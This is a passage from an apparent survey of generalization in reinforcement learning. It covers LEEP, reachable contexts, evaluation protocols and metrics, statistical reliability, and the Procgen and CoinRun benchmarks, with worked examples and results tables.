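A guessing game shows the difference. The agent sees a picture and must name it. A correct guess ends the episode, and each wrong guess costs one point. Suppose that, after training, the evidence supports three labels for a new picture:

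| Label | Probability that it is correct | Wrong guesses before it, if the agent eliminates labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.6 | 0 |
| Coat | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dress | 0.1 | 2 |

A policy that always chooses the likeliest label for a given picture says "shirt" at every step. It is right at once 60% of the time and stuck forever the other 40%. With a limit of 20 guesses, it makes 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses on average. A policy that remembers its mistakes tries "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", and makes only

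0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

wrong guesses on average. Both policies would be perfect on training pictures whose labels they had learned, so the training score can't distinguish them.

An agent without memory can do better than the fixed guess by choosing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best such policy picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In this example, the probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the agent makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average if the episode has no length limit. Choosing all three labels equally often would give an average of 2.

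They ran a version of this game with FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with ten labels. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to repeat the same guess. They compared it with one variant that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that eliminated wrong labels. All three performed equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures.

The right amount of randomness in an agent's actions depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation, so adding the same amount everywhere is not a general solution. An agent may need random moves to escape from a dead end in an unfamiliar maze, but those moves only waste time in a maze like those it trained on.

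A policy can be optimal in almost every environment the agent might face and still do badly on average. In another of their examples, the action "switch" earns 1 point per step in one environment and loses a large amount in another, while "stay" always earns nothing. If the second environment has a probability of 1% and the loss there is 200 points per step, always switching earns 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step on average. This is worse than choosing at random, even though switching is optimal 99% of the time.

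### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). Computing P(M | D) for a video game is impractical, so LEEP approximates it by training several policies on different samples of the training levels. Their experiments used four policies, each trained on levels drawn at random with replacement from the 200 available, so the four sets overlapped but were not identical.

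To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two policies are choosing between left and right. If both give left a probability of 0.9, the combined policy does too. If one gives left 0.9 and the other gives right 0.8, the combined policy gives left about 0.53 and right about 0.47. The agent therefore acts more randomly where its policies disagree. LEEP trains each policy with PPO and adds a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

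LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalization gaps. Averaged over five training runs, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish, the two had similar scores, but LEEP's varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

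Several comparisons help to explain the improvement. The PPO agents already had a bonus for random behaviour, and LEEP's four policies together used no more game experience than one PPO agent. Training four policies without the penalty helped, but less than LEEP did. Averaging the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest also gave worse results. These comparisons suggest that how the policies are linked matters, but they don't prove that better handling of uncertainty caused the gains, since the penalty may also change which features the networks learn. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a crude approximation because it represents all possible environments with a handful of samples. Its policies also have no memory, so they can't eliminate wrong answers as the best player of the guessing game would.

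Invariance and training diversity can each explain a higher test score, but LEEP suggests a third explanation, that the agent behaves more sensibly when it doesn't know what to do. LEEP trains on the same 200 levels as PPO, and its penalty does not single out irrelevant features for the policy to ignore.

### Reachable and unreachable contexts

In a fully observed problem, a context amounts to a choice of starting state. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent walks through doorways to a goal. The context sets the positions of the doorways and the goal, and the agent's starting position. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid, which shows everything that affects its future moves and rewards. Since the context can't change during the episode, the first picture already contains all of this information.

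One can therefore define a single large MDP whose states are the pictures. It has one transition rule and one reward rule for all contexts, and the context only determines which picture comes first. With training contexts that are equally likely, the probability of starting from picture o is

p_train(o) = (1 / |C_train|) × the sum of p(o | c) over all c in C_train

where |C_train| is the number of training contexts. The task is no easier in this form, because the pictures still contain all the differences between contexts. The conversion also fails if something important is invisible. A photograph of a dry-looking road doesn't reveal black ice, so two contexts could begin with the same picture and then respond differently to the brake.

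If we treat contexts as starting states, we can ask whether the agent could have encountered a test context during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, define a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it in the training environment. A context is reachable if its starting state is reachable, even if the agent never visited that state during training.

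In Four Rooms, the agent can walk anywhere but can't move a doorway or the goal. A test context is therefore reachable if a training context has the same doorways and goal, wherever the agent starts, and otherwise it is unreachable. The 2023 study trained agents on 40 starting states and built one test set of each kind. For the reachable set, the researchers changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable set, they also changed the doorways to an arrangement the agent had never seen.

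A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable test context, because an agent that starts in a reachable state can never leave the reachable states. Even a lookup table with the best action for each reachable state would get a perfect score in these contexts. Unreachable contexts usually require the agent to act in states it could not have met in training, though in some environments it can move from an unreachable state to a reachable one. More exploration during training, as in the later method Explore-Go, can therefore help directly with reachable contexts but only indirectly with unreachable ones.

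This distinction helps explain why random starts failed to expose some of the memorization in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. An agent that starts on a new square of a training maze is usually in a state it could have walked to during training. A maze with new walls is an unreachable context, even if the same generator produced both mazes. Unreachable test contexts can therefore come from the same distribution as the training contexts.

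### Contexts that change during an episode

All of these definitions fix the context for the whole episode. Researchers still define context this way, for example in *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training agents to find security weaknesses in simulated computer networks. Biedenkapp objects that this groups together all the differences between situations and treats them as static, although some of them change during an episode and some depend on what the agent does.

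Biedenkapp proposes dividing contexts into two kinds. The environment imposes allogenic factors, such as gravity, the length of a robot's limbs or the layout of a map. These tend to stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass. Autogenic factors arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal condition, such as its battery level, the wear on its motors or a goal it has set itself. These tend to change gradually, and more slowly than the agent's observations. A robot cannot change gravity, but it could learn to save energy as its battery runs down.

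Whether a factor is allogenic or autogenic depends on the point of view. Another robot is an allogenic factor, like a moving obstacle, if it follows a fixed plan whatever the agent does, but an autogenic one if it reacts to the agent. Biedenkapp also wants researchers to include contexts that are not physical quantities, such as a player's role in a team or the new speed limit when a self-driving car crosses a border.

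Some earlier work relaxed the assumption of a fixed context. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) models a context that can switch at random during an episode, and distinguishes this from contexts that stay fixed and contexts that depend on the agent's states or actions.

A designer can also describe a changing factor without a new formalism by making it part of the underlying state u. Battery level would then change from step to step like the robot's position. Biedenkapp's proposal is therefore mainly about how agents should learn. In a short position paper without experiments, Biedenkapp argues that an agent may learn better if it processes slow and fast changes separately and knows which of them it can influence.

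The division also matters for test design. An experimenter can reserve certain values of gravity for testing because the agent cannot produce them during training. Low battery levels are harder to reserve, since an agent that wastes energy will reach them in training, while one that uses less may first encounter them in the test.

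## How contexts are split and how generalization is scored

Kirk and colleagues define a benchmark as an environment combined with an evaluation protocol. The protocol specifies the training contexts, the test contexts and the sample budget, which is how much experience the agent may gather in the training contexts. In Procgen's Maze, for example, the environment's generator can produce an enormous number of mazes, and the protocol determines which ones the agent trains on and for how long.

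Studies that use the same environment can run different tests. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, recommends 500 training levels for the hard setting and trains for 200 million steps. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the 500 levels but uses 50 million steps and only eight of the 16 games. *Impoola* (2025) gives the size of the hard training set as 1,000 levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the easy setting and tests only on levels outside the training set, whereas the original protocol tests on all levels.

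A competition at NeurIPS 2020 avoided such differences by running every entrant's training code centrally. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) describe its rules in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. To measure generalization, the organizers let agents train for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each game, then tested them on 1,000 random levels. They also added four games that entrants had never seen, which made it harder to tune an algorithm to the evaluation.

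### Splitting seeds

In a seed-only environment, a single seed determines the layout, objects and colours together. Researchers can choose how many seeds the agent trains on, but not which of these features differ between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three possible splits, in which the agent trains on one seed, a small set of seeds, or all seeds except some held out for testing.

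Training on one seed and testing on all of them would require very strong generalization. An agent trained on a single maze has no reason to learn a rule that carries over to other mazes, so a low test score would reveal little about the method. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that uses this split. Cobbe and colleagues do offer single-level training in eight Procgen games, but they use it to test exploration, not generalization. They picked levels where random play almost never earns a reward, and PPO still scored zero on them after 200 million steps.

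An agent trained on a small set of seeds can do well on those levels and badly on new ones, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did after training on 10 mazes. Researchers can therefore use this split to detect overfitting and compare remedies. The result depends on the number of training levels, so a method that helps with 200 levels may make no difference with 10,000.

If the agent trains on everything except some held-out seeds, it rarely sees the same level twice and gains little from memorizing one. A good test score then shows that the agent has learned something general about the generator's levels, but not that it could have done so from limited experience. Kirk and colleagues consider this protocol a weak test of generalization, but they would still make it the standard for all RL research, instead of scoring agents on their training environment.

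The choice of split can change which method looks best. The competition ranked agents trained on 200 levels per game separately from agents trained on unlimited levels. MSRL came second with 200 levels and seventh with unlimited levels, while João Schapke came eighth with 200 levels and second with unlimited levels. Entrants could submit different programs for the two rankings, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

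### The friction and gravity example

When researchers can set the factors directly, they can decide how the test values relate to the training values. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and the strength of gravity. During training, one factor varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a right angle.

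| Friction | Gravity | Relation to training | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | On one of the training lines | Interpolation |
| 1 | 0.7 | On one of the training lines | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Both values familiar, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values familiar, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction below its training range | Extrapolation |
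| 1.1 | 1.5 | Both factors above their training ranges | Extrapolation |

New combinations of values seen in training can be harder than the term "interpolation" suggests. A robot's grip on a level floor is proportional to friction multiplied by gravity. This product never falls below 0.5 in training, but it is 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), so the robot has at most half the grip it had in training.

Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as covering new points within the convex hull of the training set, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the training points. This definition conflicts with their own examples. Here the hull is a triangle containing only points whose two values add up to at least 1.5, so it includes (0.9, 0.9) but excludes (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), which they call combinatorial. The table follows their examples, which only require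 the agent to have met each value separately.

If friction and gravity varied independently during training, the training contexts would fill the square between 0.5 and 1, and testing at (0.5, 0.5) would be interpolation. So if a study reports only the range of each factor, readers can't tell what kind of generalization it tests.

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) draw three non-overlapping sets of contexts for each simulated physical task. They use 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing within the same ranges and 20 for testing outside them. They run the agent for ten episodes in each context and report results for each set separately. Some tasks include a factor that is either +1 or −1, and switching it reverses the effect of every motor command. A compromise between the right actions for +1 and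 −1 may work in neither case, so a test can be difficult even when all its values come from the training ranges.

Kirk and colleagues rank the types of test from easiest to hardest:

1. Interpolation on a factor with a natural order, such as friction.
2. New combinations that involve a factor without an order, such as the choice of colour scheme.
3. Extrapolation on an ordered factor.
4. Extrapolation on an unordered factor, such as a kind of object that never appeared in training.

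More training contexts and wider training ranges make a test easier, and each additional factor that requires extrapolation makes it harder. Training for more steps in the same contexts helps only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues don't expect standard RL methods to extrapolate, because nothing in training shows the policy how to treat entirely new values. They think success would require prior knowledge, suitable assumptions built into the method, or adaptation during the episode. Their ranking is a general expectation, and individual cases can differ. In the example above, a friction of 0.49 is technically extrapolation, but it would make little difference to a robot trained at 0.5.

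### The generalization gap

A small generalization gap, meaning a small drop from training return to test return, is not always good, as these invented scores show:

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ranking agents only by the generalization gap would tie agent B with an agent that has learned nothing and place both above agent A, although A performs best on the test contexts. Cobbe and colleagues report a similar problem in Procgen, where some games have a fairly small gap only because both training and test performance are poor.

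The gap is also misleading when the two sets of contexts differ in difficulty. If the test mazes are smaller than the training mazes, an agent may score equally on both even though it has overfitted. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the gap as the absolute difference between the two returns, so a policy that does 3 points better in a new context has the same gap as one that does 3 points worse.

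Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap. Benchmark tasks are often unlike the intended application, so an engineer may prefer a method whose performance stays close to its training level, even if another method has a higher test return. They recommend comparing methods by test return first, and using the gap to break ties or where predictable performance matters more than high average performance. Reporting the training return as well helps explain why the test return improved. Agent A could raise its test return from 6 to 7 by raising its training return from 9 to 10 with the same gap, or by keeping its training return at 9 and narrowing the gap from 3 to 2.

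### Normalized return

Raw returns from different games don't share a scale, so averaging them would give the most weight to the games with the largest scores. Cobbe and colleagues convert each game's return R to a normalized return:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of a policy trained without seeing the game, and R_max is the highest possible score or an estimate of it. In the hard setting of CoinRun, a game about reaching a coin, these constants are 5 and 10, so a return of 8 is normalized to (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. Two extra points raise the normalized score by 0.4 in CoinRun but by 0.05 in BigFish, where the constants are 0 and 40.

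Many papers have instead divided the score on each game by PPO's score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) object in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a few games can then dominate the average. If a method matches PPO on nine games and quadruples a very low PPO score on the tenth, its average is (9 × 1 + 4) / 10 = 1.3, which looks like a 30% improvement across the games. They recommend normalizing by estimated minimum and maximum scores, as Cobbe and colleagues do.

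### How few contexts suffice

Context efficiency is how few different contexts an agent needs to train on, as distinct from sample efficiency, which is how little total experience it needs. Adding levels to a video game takes almost no effort, but a new context in robotics may require building another robot. Kirk and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that allow only a few training contexts instead of thousands, and scores based on how many contexts a method needs to reach a given test return.

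Measuring how generalization depends on training set size takes a lot of compute, because each size requires training a new agent. Cobbe and colleagues did this with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, but considered it too computationally demanding to repeat regularly and recommended a single size for routine comparisons.

Choosing training contexts carefully can reduce the number needed. Cho and colleagues train a policy in one context and measure its performance in the others. They then estimate which context would be most useful to train in next, assuming that performance falls in proportion to the distance between contexts. In their experiments on traffic control and simulated physical tasks, the method needed up to 43 times less experience than training a separate policy for every context or one policy for all of them. However, it produces several policies and uses the best one for each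 target context. Choosing that policy requires scores from the target context, and zero-shot policy transfer does not allow scores to be used this way.

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) go as far as training in a single context in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*. To make this possible, they assume that the agent can see the context, which affects the dynamics and rewards smoothly, and that it knows how a small change in the context would alter the next state and the reward. The algorithm uses this knowledge to turn recorded experience into approximate experience from a nearby context:

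new next state ≈ recorded next state + (change per unit of context) × (change in context)

Suppose a robot's recorded speed after an action is 2 metres per second, and each added unit of friction would lower it by 0.4. If friction rises by 0.1, the estimated speed is 2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.96. Chapman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the error in a fixed policy's estimated returns grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. In simulations, the method generalized about as well as domain randomization, which trains on many randomly varied settings. The approach suits machines whose physics can be written as equations, but it offers little help with mazes generated from seeds.

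### Statistical reliability

Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same contexts can end with quite different scores, because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration are partly random. Agarwal and colleagues found that deep RL papers typically use 3 to 10 runs per task and often report a single average without showing its uncertainty.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting interval estimates instead of point estimates alone. To compute an interval, you resample each game's runs at random with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and recalculate the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the overall score, the paper favours the interquartile mean. With 16 games and ten runs of each, this means discarding the 40 lowest and 40 highest of the 160 normalized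 scores and averaging the remaining 80. A single game with extreme scores then has much less influence than it would on an ordinary mean.

Agarwal and colleagues re-examined earlier comparisons of six methods on Procgen's easy setting, using ten runs per game. For each claimed improvement, they estimated, with an interval, the probability that the newer method would beat the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, this probability was only 50–70%. UCB-DrAC, which automatically chooses how to alter the agent's images during training, had only a 40–50% probability of beating PLR, which chooses levels for the agent to practise again.

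These percentages measure how often one method beats another, not how likely it is that the methods really differ. A method that wins 60% of comparisons may have a real but modest advantage. The percentages also don't reflect the size of each win, so a method that is always 1% better scores the same as one that is always twice as good. Still, a probability of 40–50% does not support the claim that UCB-DrAC improves on PLR.

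Reporting the best of several runs favours methods whose results vary widely. The NeurIPS competition did this by scoring each entrant on its highest result from three trials. On a small-data version of the Atari benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that taking maximum scores instead of final ones could explain most of the reported gains of two methods.

A confidence interval for the average also doesn't show how much individual runs differ. It narrows as researchers add runs, even if the runs vary just as much. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs failed, but their scores fell outside the usual summary of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share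 of the possible score range. If these percentiles are 100 and 850 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the spread is 75%. Their agents had no separate test contexts, but variation between runs also matters to anyone who has to deploy a policy from one training run.

The choice of contexts can also add uncertainty. If every run trains on levels 0 to 199, the variation between runs does not measure how much the result would change with a different set of 200 levels.

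### Seeds or controllable factors

Cobbe and colleagues let Procgen's generators vary as much as each game's basic design allowed, so an agent has to cope with changes in many features at once. The games run at thousands of steps per second on one CPU core, and training PPO on an easy game takes about three hours on a GPU. Seed-only testing also gives researchers less opportunity to build a method around a known list of changes, because nobody picks the factors that separate training from testing.

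Kirk and colleagues argue that this design prevents precise experiments. If an agent fails on new levels, researchers can't tell from its score whether the layout, the colours or the number of enemies caused the failure. They would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart to find out. It is also hard to verify that a test level contains a new combination of features.

Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) built *C-Procgen* by modifying Procgen's generators so that researchers can set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games. The added control makes each step take only about 10% longer. They also point out that levels within the easy setting vary greatly in difficulty, and that some are harder than levels from the hard setting. They acknowledge that having so many options makes studies harder to compare, but they provide no standard evaluation protocol, so C-Procgen is an environment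 but not yet a benchmark by Kirk and colleagues' definition.

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining procedural generation, which provides variety, with direct control over the factors under study. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets researchers set the visual style. In MiniHack, a collection of grid-based dungeon games, researchers can specify parts of a level in detail and have the generator fill in the rest.

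Such environments let researchers report separate scores for different kinds of change, which Kirk and colleagues prefer to a single number. A driving agent that scores 8 on new roads and 2 on icy ones has the same average as one that scores 5 on both, but an engineer would need the separate scores to see that the first agent shouldn't be used in winter.

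## Procedurally generated levels in CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun and Procgen build their levels from random seeds, so researchers can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on thousands of others from the same game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle new ones.

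### From a seed to a CoinRun level

The character in CoinRun starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching a stationary or moving obstacle kills the character. The coin gives the only reward, and the episode ends when the character collects it, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

A seed is the number that starts the generator's sequence of pseudo-random choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Based on the difficulty, it then picks the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. The rules and controls never change, and the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that avoids obstacles and keeps heading right will score as well as one that looks for the coin.

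The agent sees a 64 × 64 image with the character at its centre. Two small squares painted in the corner show the character's speed, which can't otherwise be read from a single image. Procgen's later version of CoinRun omits these squares, which makes the game much harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### CoinRun's level curves

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply where almost every episode used a new level. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They compared Nature-CNN, which has three convolutional layers and was popularized by DQN, with the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

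| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: test | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

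After training on 100 levels, agents with either network solved nearly all of the training levels but failed a third of new levels. For Nature-CNN, the researchers describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

The number of training levels needed also depends on the network. IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, had a generalization gap of 1.8 percentage points with 4,000 training levels, about the same as Nature-CNN with 16,000. With only 100 training levels, IMPALA-CNN did no better than Nature-CNN on new levels.

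The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize also depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a second test game, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it and has to remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, IMPALA-CNN agents with added memory solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared when they trained on 128,000 mazes.

A third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has several coins scattered over a larger level. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 points in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600, the training score fell to 10.4 while the test score rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both scores were about 16. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because the model has more to fit. Here the training score rose again with unlimited levels, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to an implicit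 curriculum in which skills that agents learn on some levels also help them on other training levels.

### Network size, regularization and noise

The researchers then fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried several ways to improve the test score. A larger IMPALA network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, generalized better than the original. Even larger networks gave diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

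They also tested four standard remedies for overfitting in supervised learning, using the original IMPALA network:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using statistics from the current batch
- data augmentation, which here covered random rectangles of the picture with random colours

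Dropout, L2 regularization, batch normalization and data augmentation all reduced the gap between training and test performance, though dropout reduced it less than L2 did. Combining L2, batch normalization and augmentation gave only slightly better test scores than using any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these methods may address similar causes of poor generalization.

Adding randomness helped more than any of these methods. In one experiment, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. Another increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. The two changes produced similar improvements. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2 regularization, so the comparison is not entirely even. The researchers also had little success combining randomness with the other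 methods, and could not identify why.

By contrast, sticky actions during training improved test scores only slightly in the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of noise to vary a good deal between environments.

### The 16 games of Procgen

The following year, CoinRun became one of the 16 games in Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a benchmark as varied as Atari in which agents could not succeed by memorizing a few levels. In every game, the seed selects the background and the artwork for objects, although some games have a larger pool of images than others. It also sets features specific to the game:

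| Game | Objective | What else the seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Platform sections, crates, obstacles |
| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | Types and timing of enemies and obstacles |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, goal position |
| Dodgeball | Hit every enemy with a ball, then reach a platform | Walls, number and positions of enemies |
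| FruitBot | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | Barriers, gaps, gates, objects |
| Chaser | Collect orbs while enemies give chase | Maze, positions of stars and enemies |
| Miner | Dig out diamonds and leave | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit |
| Jumper | Find a carrot | Layout of the open world, spikes |
| Leaper | Cross roads and a river | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
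| Maze | Find the cheese | Size and walls of the maze |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and grow | Timing and positions of other fish |
| Heist | Use keys to reach a gem | Maze, positions of locks and keys |
| Climber | Climb and collect stars | Platforms, stars, monsters |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships before time runs out | Types, timing and positions of ships |
| Ninja | Jump across ledges to a mushroom | Platforms, bombs |
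| BossFight | Destroy a large starship | Its health, attacks and number of rounds, meteors |

The generators for Maze, Heist and Chaser carve mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins separate cells until every cell is connected. Chaser's generator then removes walls until no dead ends remain. CaveFlyer and Jumper use cellular automata, which apply simple rules to turn a grid of random cells into cave-like shapes. The generators for CoinRun, Climber and Ninja build levels piece by piece. The designers believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable.

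Across a game's levels, the controls, the objective and nearly all the rules stay the same. BossFight is a partial exception, since its seed also sets how much damage the enemy ship can take. All 16 games produce images of the same size and accept the same 15 actions, though some actions do nothing in certain games.

Every level is also deterministic. Even in Chaser, where the enemies seem to move randomly, the level's seed determines their decisions. A sequence of actions that solves a level once will therefore solve it every time, so an agent with few training levels could in principle memorize a solution to each, as the Brute did for Atari games.

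### Procgen's level curves and protocols

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to measure how much variety agents need to generalize. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to the small sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In many games, the training score also rose once the training set passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. The Procgen paper suggests exploration as a reason, besides the implicit curriculum. An agent restricted to one difficult level may never find a reward, while one with many levels can start learning on the easier ones. More levels can therefore improve the test score partly by making the game easier to learn.

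In these curves, generalization begins to appear at roughly 500 training levels, the number used in the standard hard protocol. Training PPO on one hard game for the full 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on a GPU. The easy protocol, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, needs about one-eighth of the compute. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, call the easy protocol the most frequently used setting in the literature.

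Larger networks helped in Procgen too. Doubling the channels in each layer of the IMPALA network, which gives it about four times as many parameters, generally made agents learn faster and do better on new levels. Quadrupling the channels, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, generally improved both further. Some games benefited more than others. Nature-CNN, which had solved 90% of new levels in the original CoinRun after unlimited training, almost completely failed to learn in Procgen.

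### Training on a fixed sequence of levels

Many older video games present their levels in a fixed order. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this with easy Procgen levels. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through the same sequence of levels until it failed one. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game.

In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. As a result, their scores rose during training, which gave the impression of steady progress, but collapsed when they were tested on levels in random order.

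This setup could have supplied any number of levels, but an agent had to complete one to see the next. It therefore spent most of its training on the early levels, and the later ones, which it rarely reached, added little diversity. When each episode uses a randomly chosen level instead, even an agent that keeps failing sees the whole training set.

### New levels from the same generator

Both benchmarks test agents on new levels from the generator that produced their training levels. In contextual MDP terms, layout, starting state and appearance vary together across levels, while the effects of actions and the rewards stay nearly the same. A high score on new Maze levels shows that an agent can find cheese in unfamiliar mazes like those it trained on, but not that it could handle larger mazes or slippery floors.

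The standard test set includes the training levels, so an agent could be tested on a level it trained on, but the chance is tiny. CoinRun accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. If a Procgen game accepts as many, the chance that a random test level belongs to a training set of 200 is about 1 in 21 million. CoinRun's agents with unlimited levels trained on only about 2 million each, so about five in 10,000 test episodes should repeat a training level.

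Different seeds can also produce similar levels. Maze includes mazes as small as 3 × 3, which have few possible layouts, so a new seed can produce walls the agent has already seen. Excluding the training seeds from the test would not prevent this.

The choice of test levels can have a larger effect. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared two networks on Heist using three random draws of test levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05 depended on the draw. Procgen chooses these levels with an unseeded random generator by default, so retesting the same trained agent can change its score.

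### What C-Procgen adds

C-Procgen, the version of Procgen with adjustable parameters, lets researchers read and set features that the seed determines in the original. In Leaper, for example, they can check how many lanes of traffic a level has and request levels with fewer.

Tan and colleagues expose parameters such as the size of the visible area, episode length, map complexity, rewards, and the character's speed, health and jumping ability. Researchers can use them to test kinds of shift that the original benchmark leaves out. For example, training an agent on Ninja levels with up to three sections and evaluating it on levels with six would test extrapolation in layout. Reducing the character's control in mid-air would test a change in dynamics.

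C-Procgen can also report the settings of a randomly generated level. A researcher could use this to check whether an agent's failures in Leaper occur mostly in levels with many lanes. The settings can differ between copies of a game running in parallel and change between episodes, which makes it easy to raise the difficulty as an agent improves. Tan and colleagues measured the speed of their software but ran no generalization experiments with it.

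### Progress under the easy protocol

Scores on Procgen have risen considerably since 2020, but many published numbers come from different tests, so the table includes only agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. Each score is an interquartile mean of normalized returns, where 1 is roughly the best possible.

| Method | Year of result | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
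| PPO | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| PPO with HYPER++ | 2025 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PPG | 2025 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| PPG with HYPER++ | 2025 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| VSOP | 2024 | Not reported | 0.43 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 2024 | Not reported | 0.70 |
| Stabilized Q-learning | 2026 | Not reported | 0.39 |

The PPO, PPG and HYPER++ results come from *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Phasic policy gradient (PPG) extends PPO by training the policy and the value function partly in separate phases, which lets it learn more from the same experience. HYPER++ can be added to either algorithm. It represents game states in hyperbolic space, whose volume grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of possible futures in a game grows with each move. It also includes several changes that stabilize training.

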